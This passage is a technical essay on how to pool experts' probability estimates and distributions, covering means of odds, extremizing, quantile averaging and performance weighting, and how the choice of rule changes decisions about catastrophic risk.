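Neither property shows what the experts' answers are evidence of. Suppose three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each tells you privately that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither of them can be holding the king, so the third player is certain to win, even though any average of the two answers is 50%.

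Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when common rules for combining two reports give exactly the right probability. The arithmetic mean is right if the reports describe two equally likely cases, only one of which is real. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of Cambridge in England and an 80% chance of being true of Cambridge in Massachusetts, and a question is equally likely to be about either city, the claim's probability is 55%.

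Multiplying the odds is right if the experts started from even odds and then collected independent evidence. If two such experts both say 80%, the combined probability is 94%, because each expert's evidence favours the event by four to one. If they instead shared a starting probability of π, the combined odds are o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π, where o₁ and o₂ are the odds each expert reports. In Mennen's example, this correction reverses the conclusion. Two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started at 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started at 10%, both found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%.

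The geometric mean of odds is exact in fewer situations. One is when both sources had the same evidence and drew the same conclusion, in which case the arithmetic mean works equally well. Another is when both sources exaggerate by reporting the square of the odds their own evidence justifies. For example, if each source's independent evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1 but each reports 16 to 1, the geometric mean is 16 to 1, which is what their combined evidence justifies. This case contradicts Mennen's claim that averaging log-odds is never correct, though few panels of experts are likely to exaggerate by exactly this much.

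Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the experts share all their information and differ only in how they interpret it, and multiplicative pooling when their information is private. The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament exchanged arguments for months, which brings them closer to the first case. But they still disagreed by orders of magnitude, perhaps because they held incompatible models of how AI will develop. If one of those models is roughly right, their estimates are like the two possible Cambridges, and the arithmetic mean is the better choice.

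### How much an extreme estimate should count

Many people who average log-odds do so because the arithmetic mean barely responds to very low estimates. If one expert says 10%, the mean is about 5% whether a second says one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Averaging log-odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a similar example in which a poorly informed weather model puts the chance of a direct hit from a hurricane at 20% and a well-informed one puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is roughly 10%, almost entirely determined by the poorly informed model, whereas averaging log-odds gives 1.6%. They argue that a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often things happen, needs good evidence to go as low as 0.1%.

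Experts who answer 50% because they have no idea cause the same problem. If four people say 1% and one says 50%, the arithmetic mean gives 10.8% and the geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%.

Mennen replies that an extreme probability isn't always a sign of strong evidence. Suppose one person gives every sequence of 20 coin tosses the same probability, about one in a million, and another gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second person's number is more moderate, but that person is claiming to know something remarkable. Similarly, if everyone would give a catastrophe 1% without specialist knowledge, an expert who says 20% has moved further from there in log-odds than one who says 0.1%.

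Log-odds are also unbounded, so a single careless answer can move their average by any amount. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 0.9%. If the tenth says zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever the others think. The arithmetic mean is 9% in both cases.

Careless answers can be too high as well. A commenter on Mennen's essay imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes the ticket seem well worth buying, while the median is still one in 100 million. Another commenter replied with an example that has the same numbers but in which the outlier is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the sequence's length and say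 one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

A third commenter simulated a case that favours averaging log-odds. The chance of an event starts at one half and moves as news arrives, and each expert sees it at a random moment without knowing how late that moment is. More extreme forecasts tend to come from experts who looked later and so know more. Averaging log-odds gives those forecasts more weight than the arithmetic mean does, and it beat the arithmetic mean across a wide range of settings. Mennen accepted this as a compelling example.

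### A sure gain against a long shot

The method used to combine experts' probabilities can change which option has the higher expected value. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. Using the arithmetic mean of their probabilities, the gamble has an expected value of about 25, so a risk-neutral chooser should take it. Using the geometric mean of their odds, its expected value is about 5, so she should choose the certain 10.

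If the second expert had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still make the gamble worth 25. The geometric mean of odds would give a probability of about one in 95,000, and the gamble would be worth less than the sure 10 even if the prize were 500,000. That seems wrong if there is any serious chance that the first expert is right. Accepting the pooled probability of 1.04% in the original case amounts to giving the first expert just under a one in ten chance of being right. If the second expert says one in a billion, that implied chance falls to about one in 9,500, merely because the second expert is more confident.

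A supporter of the geometric mean can answer that a careful forecaster who says one in a billion must have overwhelming evidence. This would be a good answer for forecasters with long records of calibration, but scientists sometimes report a calculation's result as their probability without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong.

The example also led to the objection, strictly speaking a mistaken one, that forecasting scores are the wrong test of a pooling rule for such choices. The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the true probability, which an expected-value calculation also needs.

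But the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If the true chance is 5.05%, a forecast of 1.04% worsens the expected score by 0.0016, the square of the difference, but cuts the estimated value of the gamble by four fifths. We would need nearly 500 independent questions of this kind to be reasonably sure which forecast scores better.

### Scores on questions with known answers

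The best-known comparison is by Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), who used about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further. The best value of d was between about 1.2 and 3.9, which is a wide range given how much d affects small probabilities. Seaver (1978) found little difference between the two means when 11 groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, but the probabilities in that experiment were all between 5% and 95%.

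Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, provides a larger sample. On about 850 resolved yes/no questions, the three basic rules ranked in the same order as in Satopää and colleagues' data, and a later run with 899 questions gave almost identical scores. The table shows the later run and a separate check on 330 more recent questions.

| Rule | Equal weights, 899 questions | More weight on recent forecasts, 899 questions | More weight on recent forecasts, 330 recent questions |
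|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.090 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean's score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the geometric mean of odds. On the newer questions, the difference between the rules shrank to 0.004.

The latest evidence is about language models. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how often the combined forecast of two models could match a third model that was better than either. They used 1,121 pairs on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean succeeded for 6.2% of pairs and the log-odds mean for 4.6%, although the log-odds mean came within 5% of the better model's Brier score slightly more often. With weights fitted on a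 random half of the questions and tested on the other half, the linear rule succeeded for 28.1% of pairs and the log-odds rule for 7.5%. They also describe a 2026 study by Douven, in which rules trained on the forecasts of fifteen language models beat both the individual models and the classical formulas.

The clear advantage of log-odds in the human data does not appear in these results. The pairs overlap heavily, so they provide far fewer than 1,121 independent tests. The learned linear weights also need not sum to one, so that rule is more flexible than an ordinary average. Still, in both the Metaculus and the ForecastBench data, the choice of weights mattered more than the choice between probabilities and log-odds.

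Theory doesn't settle which rule should score better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the arithmetic mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, and that the argument for this doesn't carry over directly to log-odds. For experts at 10% and 1%, the mean's score is better than that average by 0.002 whether or not the event happens. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the geometric mean of odds has the same guarantee under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Each rule therefore has a guarantee under one score, but the Metaculus results show that the other rule can still do better on that score in practice.

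Scoring these rules only on correct yes/no calls would not help us choose between them. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two reports, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds all fall on the same side of 50%. The rules can still put a probability on different sides of 1% or 5%, the thresholds people usually use to decide whether to guard against a catastrophe.

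### Extremizing from a baseline

Extremizing makes sense if experts hold different pieces of evidence. When several people have each moved from 50% to 80% for separate reasons, their combined evidence supports a probability above 80%. It is hard to know how far to extremize, and an analyst who picks the value of d that would have worked best on past questions may be fitting noise.

In another paper from 2021, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor without fitting it to data. They assumed that an adversary chooses what each expert knows so as to make the pooled estimate as bad as possible. The one restriction is that experts' information has diminishing returns, so an extra expert adds less to a large group than to a small one. The card game breaks this restriction, since the second player's answer is worth far more once you have heard the first. Among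 rules that extremize a simple average by a fixed factor, the best worst-case performance comes from

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

This is about 1.29 for two experts and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. The rule also moves the average away from a baseline b that represents what everyone believed at the start, which need not be one half:

pooled log-odds = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

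The theorem is about estimates of a quantity, and applying it to log-odds is an analogy, but it worked well on the 899 Metaculus questions. With equal weights on the forecasters, extremizing from one half improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.126. Extremizing from 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", improved it to 0.120. The analyst knew that share only in hindsight, although it seems to have been fairly stable over time. Neyman has cautioned that data should determine the extremizing factor where possible.

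For a catastrophe, the baseline matters more than the extremizing factor d. With experts at 10% and 1% and d at 1.29, extremizing from one half gives 1.2%. Extremizing from a baseline of 10% gives 2.3%, and from a baseline of 1% it gives 4.5%, which is higher than the unextremized 3.2%. An analyst who extremizes from one half out of habit is assuming a prior probability of 50% for the catastrophe.

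### From frequent questions to rare events

No similar record can exist for human extinction. Every extinction forecast that anyone has been able to score has resolved "no", so the lowest forecasts have the best scores, and would have them even if the risk had been high. Forecasts of smaller disasters avoid this problem, but such disasters are rare, so scores accumulate slowly. Accuracy on other subjects is not an obvious source of weights either, because the specialists' near-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was not meaningfully related to their long-term estimates of risk.

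The reason log-odds do well on ordinary questions may not apply to catastrophes either. Forecasts about an election or a treaty tend to move towards 0 or 1 as the deadline approaches, so the extreme ones often come from people with the latest news, as in the simulation. When experts estimate the risk of extinction by 2100, none of them can have news about most of the century. A very low estimate could equally come from a strong argument or from a model that leaves out the main danger.

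Answers of zero are a practical problem for the geometric mean of odds because, taken literally, they make it zero. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one respondent in twenty or more said zero. An analyst can replace each zero with a tiny number, but if 5% of the answers are zeros, using one in a trillion instead of one in a million halves the pooled odds. The median and the arithmetic mean hardly depend on that choice.

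The forecasting record is therefore a weak reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds when experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. If they disagree because they hold rival models, and we can't tell whose is right, the arithmetic mean is better supported, with each expert's probability weighted by how much we trust their model. For the 2023 survey, that suggests a probability nearer 16% than 5%, unless we have reason to think the respondents who gave high answers were less reliable than the rest.

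## How should whole distributions with two peaks be combined?

An expert can give a whole distribution over the value of the future instead of a single probability of catastrophe. Depending on the rule used to combine several experts' distributions, the result can keep two peaks, merge them into one, or have a new peak at a value that every expert considered impossible. The linear and logarithmic pools can both combine whole distributions. Many analysts use a third rule, quantile averaging, because experts often report a few percentiles rather than a full curve.

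### How to carry out each rule

For a linear pool, we take the weighted average of the experts' densities at every value x:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

The weights sum to one, so the pool is a mixture of the experts' distributions. Averaging the cumulative curves, which give the probability of a result at or below x, produces the same distribution.

For a logarithmic pool, we raise each expert's density to the power of that expert's weight, multiply the results, and divide by the area under the product so that the total probability is one. With two equally weighted experts, the pooled density is proportional to √(f₁(x) × f₂(x)).

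For quantile averaging, we choose a percentile, look up the value each expert gives for it, and average those values. Repeating this for every percentile gives the whole distribution. If Qᵢ(u) is the value that expert i thinks the outcome has probability u of not exceeding, then

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) describes linear pooling as vertical averaging because it averages the heights of the cumulative curves at a fixed value. Quantile averaging is horizontal because it averages the curves' positions at a fixed height.

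The table shows a small example from Hartley's *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement* (2020). Each expert spreads probability evenly between neighbouring percentiles.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 25th percentile | 1.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.375 |
| Median | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 75th percentile | 3.75 | 12.5 | 10 | 8.125 |
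| Maximum | 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 |

The quantile average gives no probability to values below 2.5 or above 10, where the linear pool puts half of its probability. The logarithmic pool doesn't exist in this case because the experts' ranges meet only at 5. At every other value one of the densities is zero, so their product has no area to rescale.

### When only two values are possible

Suppose two experts agree that the future will be worth either 0 or 1. The optimist gives 0 a probability of 30% and the pessimist gives it 70%. The linear pool puts (30% + 70%)/2 = 50% on each value. The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' probabilities, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 for 0 and 0.7 × 0.3 for 1. These products are equal, so after rescaling it also puts 50% on each value.

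Quantile averaging gives a different distribution, with 30% on 0, 40% on 0.5 and 30% on 1. Both experts say 0 up to the 30th percentile and 1 above the 70th. Between those percentiles the pessimist says 0 and the optimist says 1, which averages to 0.5. The mean is still 0.5, but the most likely value is now also 0.5, which both experts thought impossible.

Taylor and Meng restrict their analysis to cumulative curves that rise everywhere, because a percentile is ambiguous where a curve is flat. The ambiguity is harmless here, since it affects only the 30th and 70th percentiles.

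The distortion is worse when the probabilities are small. If two experts put 10% and 1% on a worthless future, quantile averaging puts 1% on a worthless future, 9% on a future worth 0.5, and 90% on a future worth 1. With any number of experts, the combined probability of a worthless future is the lowest that anyone gave, because a percentile averages to 0 only if every expert's value for it is 0. One expert who rules out a worthless future can remove it from the combined distribution. The logarithmic pool has the same weakness, but the linear pool doesn't.

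### When each expert has one narrow peak

Now suppose each expert is confident, but in a different value. The pessimist's distribution is a bell curve centred on 0.1 and the optimist's is one centred on 0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The linear pool keeps both peaks and gives each peak half of the probability. The logarithmic pool and the quantile average each have a single peak at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Both experts considered a value of 0.5 practically impossible, since it lies 20 standard deviations from the centre of each expert's distribution.

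The product of the two densities is tiny everywhere but largest halfway between them, and rescaling multiplies it by about 7 × 10⁸⁶ to form the peak. Quantile averaging forms the peak by sliding each curve to the middle. *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions* (2025) uses a more general form of quantile averaging, in which the combined distribution minimizes the average squared distance that probability must move from the experts' distributions. In one dimension, this distribution is the quantile average.

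Quantile averaging can preserve two peaks. If both experts put 30% in a lower cluster and 70% in an upper one, but one places the upper cluster at 0.90 and the other at 0.96, the quantile average keeps two clusters and puts the upper one at 0.93. It assigns probability to middling outcomes when experts disagree about how much belongs in each cluster.

### Means, tails and caution

The table compares the combined distributions. Its last column gives the guaranteed value that a decision-maker with square-root utility, the form of risk aversion used earlier, would find as good as each distribution.

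| Example | Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a value below 0.2 | Equally good guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 1 | linear or logarithmic | 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Only 0 and 1 | quantile | 0.5 | 0.39 | 30% | 0.34 |
| Two bell curves | linear | 0.5 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.40 |
| Two bell curves | logarithmic or quantile | 0.5 | 0.02 | almost zero | 0.50 |

The cautious decision-maker would accept a guaranteed 0.45 over the future the bell curves describe under the linear pool, but not under the other two rules. A risk-neutral decision-maker would refuse it under all three, because the mean is always 0.5.

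Linear pooling and quantile averaging give the same mean when they use the same weights. A distribution's mean is the average of its values over all percentiles, so averaging the experts' values at each percentile also averages their means, as linear pooling does. The logarithmic pool has the same mean here only because the bell curves are equally wide. If the pessimist's standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the logarithmic pool's mean would fall from 0.5 to 0.26, because this method gives the more confident expert more influence. A risk-neutral decision-maker would then accept the guaranteed 0.45 under the logarithmic pool and refuse it under the others.

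The variances explain the differences in the tails. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of a linear pool as the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means. For the bell curves this is 0.0004 + 0.16, so nearly all of it comes from the distance between the experts' means. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the variance of an equally weighted quantile average is never more than the average of the experts' variances. Moving the experts' distributions further apart doesn't make this combined distribution any wider.

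The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale used to measure outcomes. If one expert's median for the future is 10¹⁰ happy lives and another's is 10⁵⁰, the combined median is about 5 × 10⁴⁹ when we average the numbers of lives and 10³⁰ when we average their logarithms. The linear and logarithmic pools give the same probabilities on either scale.

A risk-averse decision-maker has to choose whether to average percentiles of value or of utility. In the two-value example, averaging percentiles of square-root utility gives the middle 40% a utility of 0.5, which corresponds to a value of 0.25 rather than 0.5. Expected utility is then 0.5, the same as under the linear pool, and the guaranteed value she would find equally good falls from 0.34 back to 0.25. The higher figure came entirely from averaging percentiles of value instead of utility. With any utility function, averaging percentiles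 of utility gives the same expected utility as the linear pool, because the two rules always agree on the mean of whatever quantity we average.

### Why anyone would average quantiles

The best argument for quantile averaging is that a linear pool can be too wide. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show that a linear pool of expert distributions is underconfident when each distribution has the right spread.

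Suppose a quantity is the sum of two independent parts, each of which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. One expert knows the first part and another knows the second. Each gives a bell curve centred on the known part with a variance of 1, which is exactly right given what that expert knows. The linear pool then has an average variance of 1.5, but the average squared distance between its mean and the true value is only 0.5. The quantile average has a variance of 1, so it is also too wide, but by less. (The experts could work out the exact answer by adding their two parts, which no averaging rule does.)

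Experts may also agree on a distribution's shape and spread but misplace its centre. If the right distribution and the experts' random errors in placing its centre both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a linear pool of many experts has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The errors cancel in the quantile average, so it approaches the right distribution. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows that if every expert uses the same basic shape, shifted and stretched differently, the quantile average has that shape too, with the average shift and stretch. A linear pool can have several peaks even when each expert's distribution has only one.

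Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the two rules in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and a lower variance. They also tested both rules on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better when the linear pool was underconfident and, more surprisingly, when it was overconfident, even though a narrower distribution should make overconfidence worse. They suggest that the quantile average can make up for this by having a better shape.

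Economists who forecast next year's growth mostly use similar data and disagree by modest amounts, so this success is weak evidence about how to combine forecasts from experts who expect entirely different futures. Results in other fields are mixed. According to Taylor and Meng, two studies of electricity prices favoured linear pooling and a third favoured quantile averaging, while the two rules were about equally accurate for wave heights.

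### Weighting experts by their performance

Both rules can give some experts more weight than others. Cooke developed a widely used method for setting the weights of a linear pool, which Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, says analysts have applied in 107 panels of, on average, 11 experts. It works as follows:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest, and for about 14 calibration questions from the same field whose true answers the analyst knows or will learn.
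2. For each calibration question, the analyst notes whether the true answer fell below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, or above the 95th. An accurate expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers in these four intervals.
3. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that an accurate expert's results would differ from those shares by at least as much. It runs from 0 to 1.
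4. The expert's informativeness measures how concentrated the stated distributions are, compared with a broad background distribution covering the plausible range.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and uses them as weights. Some versions also exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

To calculate statistical accuracy for n questions, the analyst adds up s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals, where s is the observed share of true answers in an interval and p is the expected share. The analyst then multiplies the sum by 2n and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If an expert answers ten questions and the true answers fall into the four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, the accuracy is 0.83. For an overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, it is 0.002. Even if the overconfident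 expert were four times as informative, the first expert would still get about 99% of the weight. Statistical accuracy can vary by many orders of magnitude and informativeness usually can't, so experts can't earn much weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the truth.

In the bell-curve example, performance weights would change the sizes of the two peaks without moving them. If the optimist received 80% of the weight, the pessimist's peak would hold 20% of the probability. Calibration questions are hard to find for the long-run future, since nobody knows the true value of any comparable future.

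### The test on 49 panels

Cooke used calibration questions to compare three ways of combining experts: the quantile average, an equally weighted linear pool and a performance-weighted one. The data came from 49 panels since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions in fields such as health, volcanoes and oil prices.

| | Quantile average | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
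| Panels in which the test rejects accuracy at the 5% level | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Panels in which it rejects accuracy at the 0.1% level | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Average statistical accuracy | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Average informativeness | 1.03 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Panels with the highest combined score | 4 | 5 | 40 |

Even if a method's distributions were accurate, the test would reject them by chance in two or three of the 49 panels. It rejected both linear pools in about that many panels and the quantile average in far more. The quantile average was about as informative as the performance-weighted pool but much less accurate.

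The 40 wins for performance weights are weaker evidence than they look, because the comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. The comparison between equal weights and quantile averaging doesn't have this problem, since neither method uses the answers. But with only about a dozen questions per panel, the test can miss moderate inaccuracy, so passing it doesn't show that a pool is well calibrated.

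Most experts in these panels were too confident, and only 140 of the 530 would pass the same test individually. A linear pool helps offset overconfidence by widening the combined distribution, which a quantile average doesn't do. Quantile averaging might do better with a panel of well-calibrated or overly cautious experts.

In one panel on oil, the equally weighted pool had an accuracy of 0.88 and the quantile average about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In another panel, on the effect of IQ on earnings, the figures were 0.70 and 0.45. Both panels included experts whose 90% ranges didn't overlap, so an analyst couldn't have predicted the difference from the experts' disagreement alone. Across the 49 panels, neither the number of experts nor the number of questions was a good predictor.

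### Averaging single best guesses

The median of a quantile average is the average of the experts' medians, so the same data can be used to test averaged medians as point forecasts. Cooke measured each forecast's error as a multiple of the true value. The mean error was 1,472 for the averaged medians, 3.8 for the median of an equally weighted pool, and 2.2 for the median of a performance-weighted pool. A few enormous misses account for most of the first figure. The geometric means of the errors, which those misses affect far less, were 0.63, 0.43 and 0.38 respectively. By this measure the averaged medians still did worst, but their error was about 1.5 times that of the pools rather than several hundred times.

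Cooke's later study of 40 larger panels, with more than 10,000 forecasts, found that the errors have such a heavy tail that their average does not converge as the number of forecasts grows. Averaging the medians was barely better than picking an expert at random. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) recommends combining experts' distributions and never their point estimates. Adding experts made the averaged point forecasts worse, but when experts gave distributions, accuracy improved with more experts and with more diverse ones.

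Extreme errors are less of a danger on a scale from 0 to 1, but averaging medians can still mislead. If two experts have narrow peaks at 0.1 and a third has one at 0.9, the average of their medians is about 0.37, where none of them puts any appreciable probability. The median of the linear pool is about 0.11, within the cluster that most of them expect, but only the full distribution shows the one-in-three chance of an outcome near 0.9.

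### Methods between the extremes

Several methods try to narrow a linear pool less drastically than quantile averaging does. Gneiting and Ranjan propose either narrowing each expert's distribution by a factor c before pooling or passing the pool's cumulative probabilities through an adjustable curve. Neither method can put much probability in a gap that the experts leave almost empty, so both preserve widely separated peaks. They also can't reduce the spread that comes from the distance between the peaks. In the bell-curve example, shrinking both curves to single points would lower the overall standard deviation only from 0.4005 to 0.4.

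*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) takes the median of the experts' cumulative probabilities at each value, instead of the mean as in a linear pool. When experts are independent and well calibrated, the result is better calibrated than a linear pool. But the median can erase a minority view. If two experts have the same narrow peak at 0.9 and a third has one at 0.1, the combined distribution is exactly that of the first two, and the chance of a very bad future is almost zero, compared with 33% in a linear pool. Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities at each value and averages the rest, also erases a lone dissenter's view.

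Taylor and Meng proposed angular averaging, which averages the cumulative curves along sloping lines. A line at 0° gives quantile averaging, and one at 90° gives the linear pool. The analyst chooses the angle that would have worked best on past data. The mean is the same at every angle, and the variance never exceeds that of the linear pool.

Averaging at an intermediate angle can remove the two peaks rather than just weaken them. If both axes run from 0 to 1 on the same scale, averaging the two bell curves at 45° puts about 20% of the probability close to 0.5 and spreads the rest almost evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. Only angles steeper than about 51° leave a gap between two separate groups. Yu, Taylor and Meng let the angle vary across the distribution in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, after finding in COVID-19 death forecasts that vertical averaging can be better for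 some percentiles and horizontal averaging for others. Fitting these angles requires past outcomes, which don't exist for the long-run future.

A different family connects the linear and logarithmic pools. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study the generalized mean of order r, which for two experts is

((f₁(x)ʳ + f₂(x)ʳ)/2)^(1/r)

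rescaled to have a total area of one. Setting r to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting r approach 0 gives the logarithmic pool. They prove that for any r from 0 to 1, the logarithm of the combined density at the true outcome is at least the average of the experts' log densities there. Outside that range the guarantee fails. Below 0 it can fail where the experts strongly disagree, and above 1 where they agree.

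The proof has two steps. First, when r is 0 or more, the generalized mean before rescaling is at least as large as the geometric mean, whose log is the average of the experts' log densities. Second, when r is at most 1, the generalized mean is no larger than the arithmetic mean, so the total area under it is at most one, and rescaling cannot lower the density.

They also tested the family on groups of ten neural networks that classified images or film reviews. The best r was about 0.3 to 0.5 for skin lesions, 0.6 to 1 for film reviews and slightly above 1 for everyday images, so neither classical pool was best in every case.

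When the peaks are far apart, intermediate values of r give almost the same result as the linear pool. In the bell-curve example, even r = 0.01 leaves half of the probability in each original peak, and the single peak in the middle dominates only when r is within a few thousandths of zero. The guarantee is also weak here. If the true value is 0.1, the logarithmic pool's density there is about e⁻²⁰⁰ times the pessimist's. That satisfies the guarantee, because the average of the experts' log densities corresponds to e⁻⁴⁰⁰ times the pessimist's density, but it still gives practically no probability to values near the true one. The linear pool's density there is half of the pessimist's.

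Mixture models keep the clusters but don't need a separate component for every expert. *A finite mixture modelling perspective for combining experts' opinions* (Makariou, Barrieu and Tzougas, 2021) allows the components to have different shapes and uses the result to calculate risk measures based on percentiles. Two components might represent forty experts in two camps, each weighted by the size of its camp or by how much we trust it. Percentiles can be very sensitive to these weights when the combined distribution has two peaks. In the linear pool of the two bell curves, the 49th percentile is about 0.14 and the 51st about 0.86, so a tiny change in the weights could move the median from one cluster to the other.

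### Rival hypotheses or noise

Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing the rule based on why the experts differ. If their distributions describe alternative possibilities, one of which may be right, their differences reflect real uncertainty, which a linear pool preserves. If the distributions are noisy versions of one underlying distribution, quantile averaging removes the noise.

Four models of an epidemic among 1,000 people illustrate the difference between a linear pool and a quantile average. Two models assumed that immunity lasts, and two assumed that it wanes, so people can catch the disease again. Over a year, the waning models predicted either 500 to 1,000 infections, if the disease died out after one wave, or 1,500 to 2,000, if it persisted. The linear pool kept both peaks, but the quantile average moved the upper one to between 1,000 and 1,500 infections, a range to which neither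 kind of model gave much probability.

They then simulated outcomes under ten sets of assumptions, half with waning immunity and half without. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. The linear pool did better for 84% of the simulated outcomes. But the highest weekly case count hardly depends on waning, so the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spreads. For that quantity, the quantile average did better for 54% of outcomes, rising to 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. These scores partly reflect the simulation's setup, since its outcomes came from the same competing assumptions as the models. Still, they show that the better rule can change from one quantity to another, even with the same models.

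When all four models allowed for both kinds of immunity, the two rules gave similar distributions of total infections. This suggests asking each expert for a distribution that includes the rival hypotheses, since the choice of rule then matters less. Doing so helps only if the experts give those hypotheses similar probabilities, as these models did. In the two-value example, the optimist and the pessimist each allowed for both outcomes but gave them different probabilities, and quantile averaging put 40% on a third outcome that neither thought possible.

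Howerton and colleagues mention that forecasts from experts in two camps could be combined using one rule within each camp and another between camps. We could average quantiles among the pessimists and separately among the optimists, then combine the two results in a linear pool. This would remove small differences within each camp and keep both peaks sharp and in place. The analyst would have to decide who belongs to which camp, and people whose views lie between the two could pull a camp's average towards the middle.

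## What should a decision-maker do when the combining rule settles the choice?

Suppose three experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.5%, 1% and 60%. A proposed policy would halve the risk but make the future 5% less valuable if no catastrophe happens. Whether a risk-neutral decision-maker adopts the policy depends on how she combines the three estimates.

Let a catastrophe be worth 0 and a good future 1, and let r be the risk of catastrophe without the policy. The expected value is 1 − r without the policy and 0.95(1 − r/2), or 0.95 − 0.475r, with it. The policy's net benefit is therefore 0.525r − 0.05, which is positive when r is above 0.05/0.525, or about 9.5%.

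The arithmetic mean of the estimates is 20.5%, which gives the policy a net benefit of 0.058. The geometric mean of odds is about 4.1%, which gives it a net loss of 0.029. The median is 1%, which gives it a net loss of 0.045.

### Which estimate matters to which rule

Changing one estimate at a time shows what each rule responds to.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
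|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 60% | 20.5%, adopt | 4.1%, reject | 1%, reject |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 60% | 20.3%, adopt | 0.25%, reject | 1%, reject |
| 0.5%, 1%, 25% | 8.8%, reject | 2.5%, reject | 1%, reject |
| 0.5%, 10%, 60% | 23.5%, adopt | 8.6%, reject | 10%, adopt |
| 0.5%, 1%, 99% | 33.5%, adopt | 14.6%, adopt | 1%, reject |

The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the other two estimates stay the same, the arithmetic mean favours the policy whenever the alarmed expert's estimate is above about 27%, while the geometric mean of odds favours it only above about 96%. Reducing the lowest estimate to one in a million cuts the geometric mean to a sixteenth of its original value but hardly affects the arithmetic mean. The median depends only on the middle estimate.

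In a linear pool where the two sceptics have equal weights, the policy is worthwhile only if the alarmed expert gets more than about 15% of the total weight. Accepting the geometric mean's 4.1% is equivalent to giving that expert a weight of 5.6%, and accepting the median is equivalent to a weight of 0.4%. The decision-maker may find it easier to judge whether the alarmed expert deserves more than 15% of the weight than to choose between formulas.

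### What the combined estimate is for

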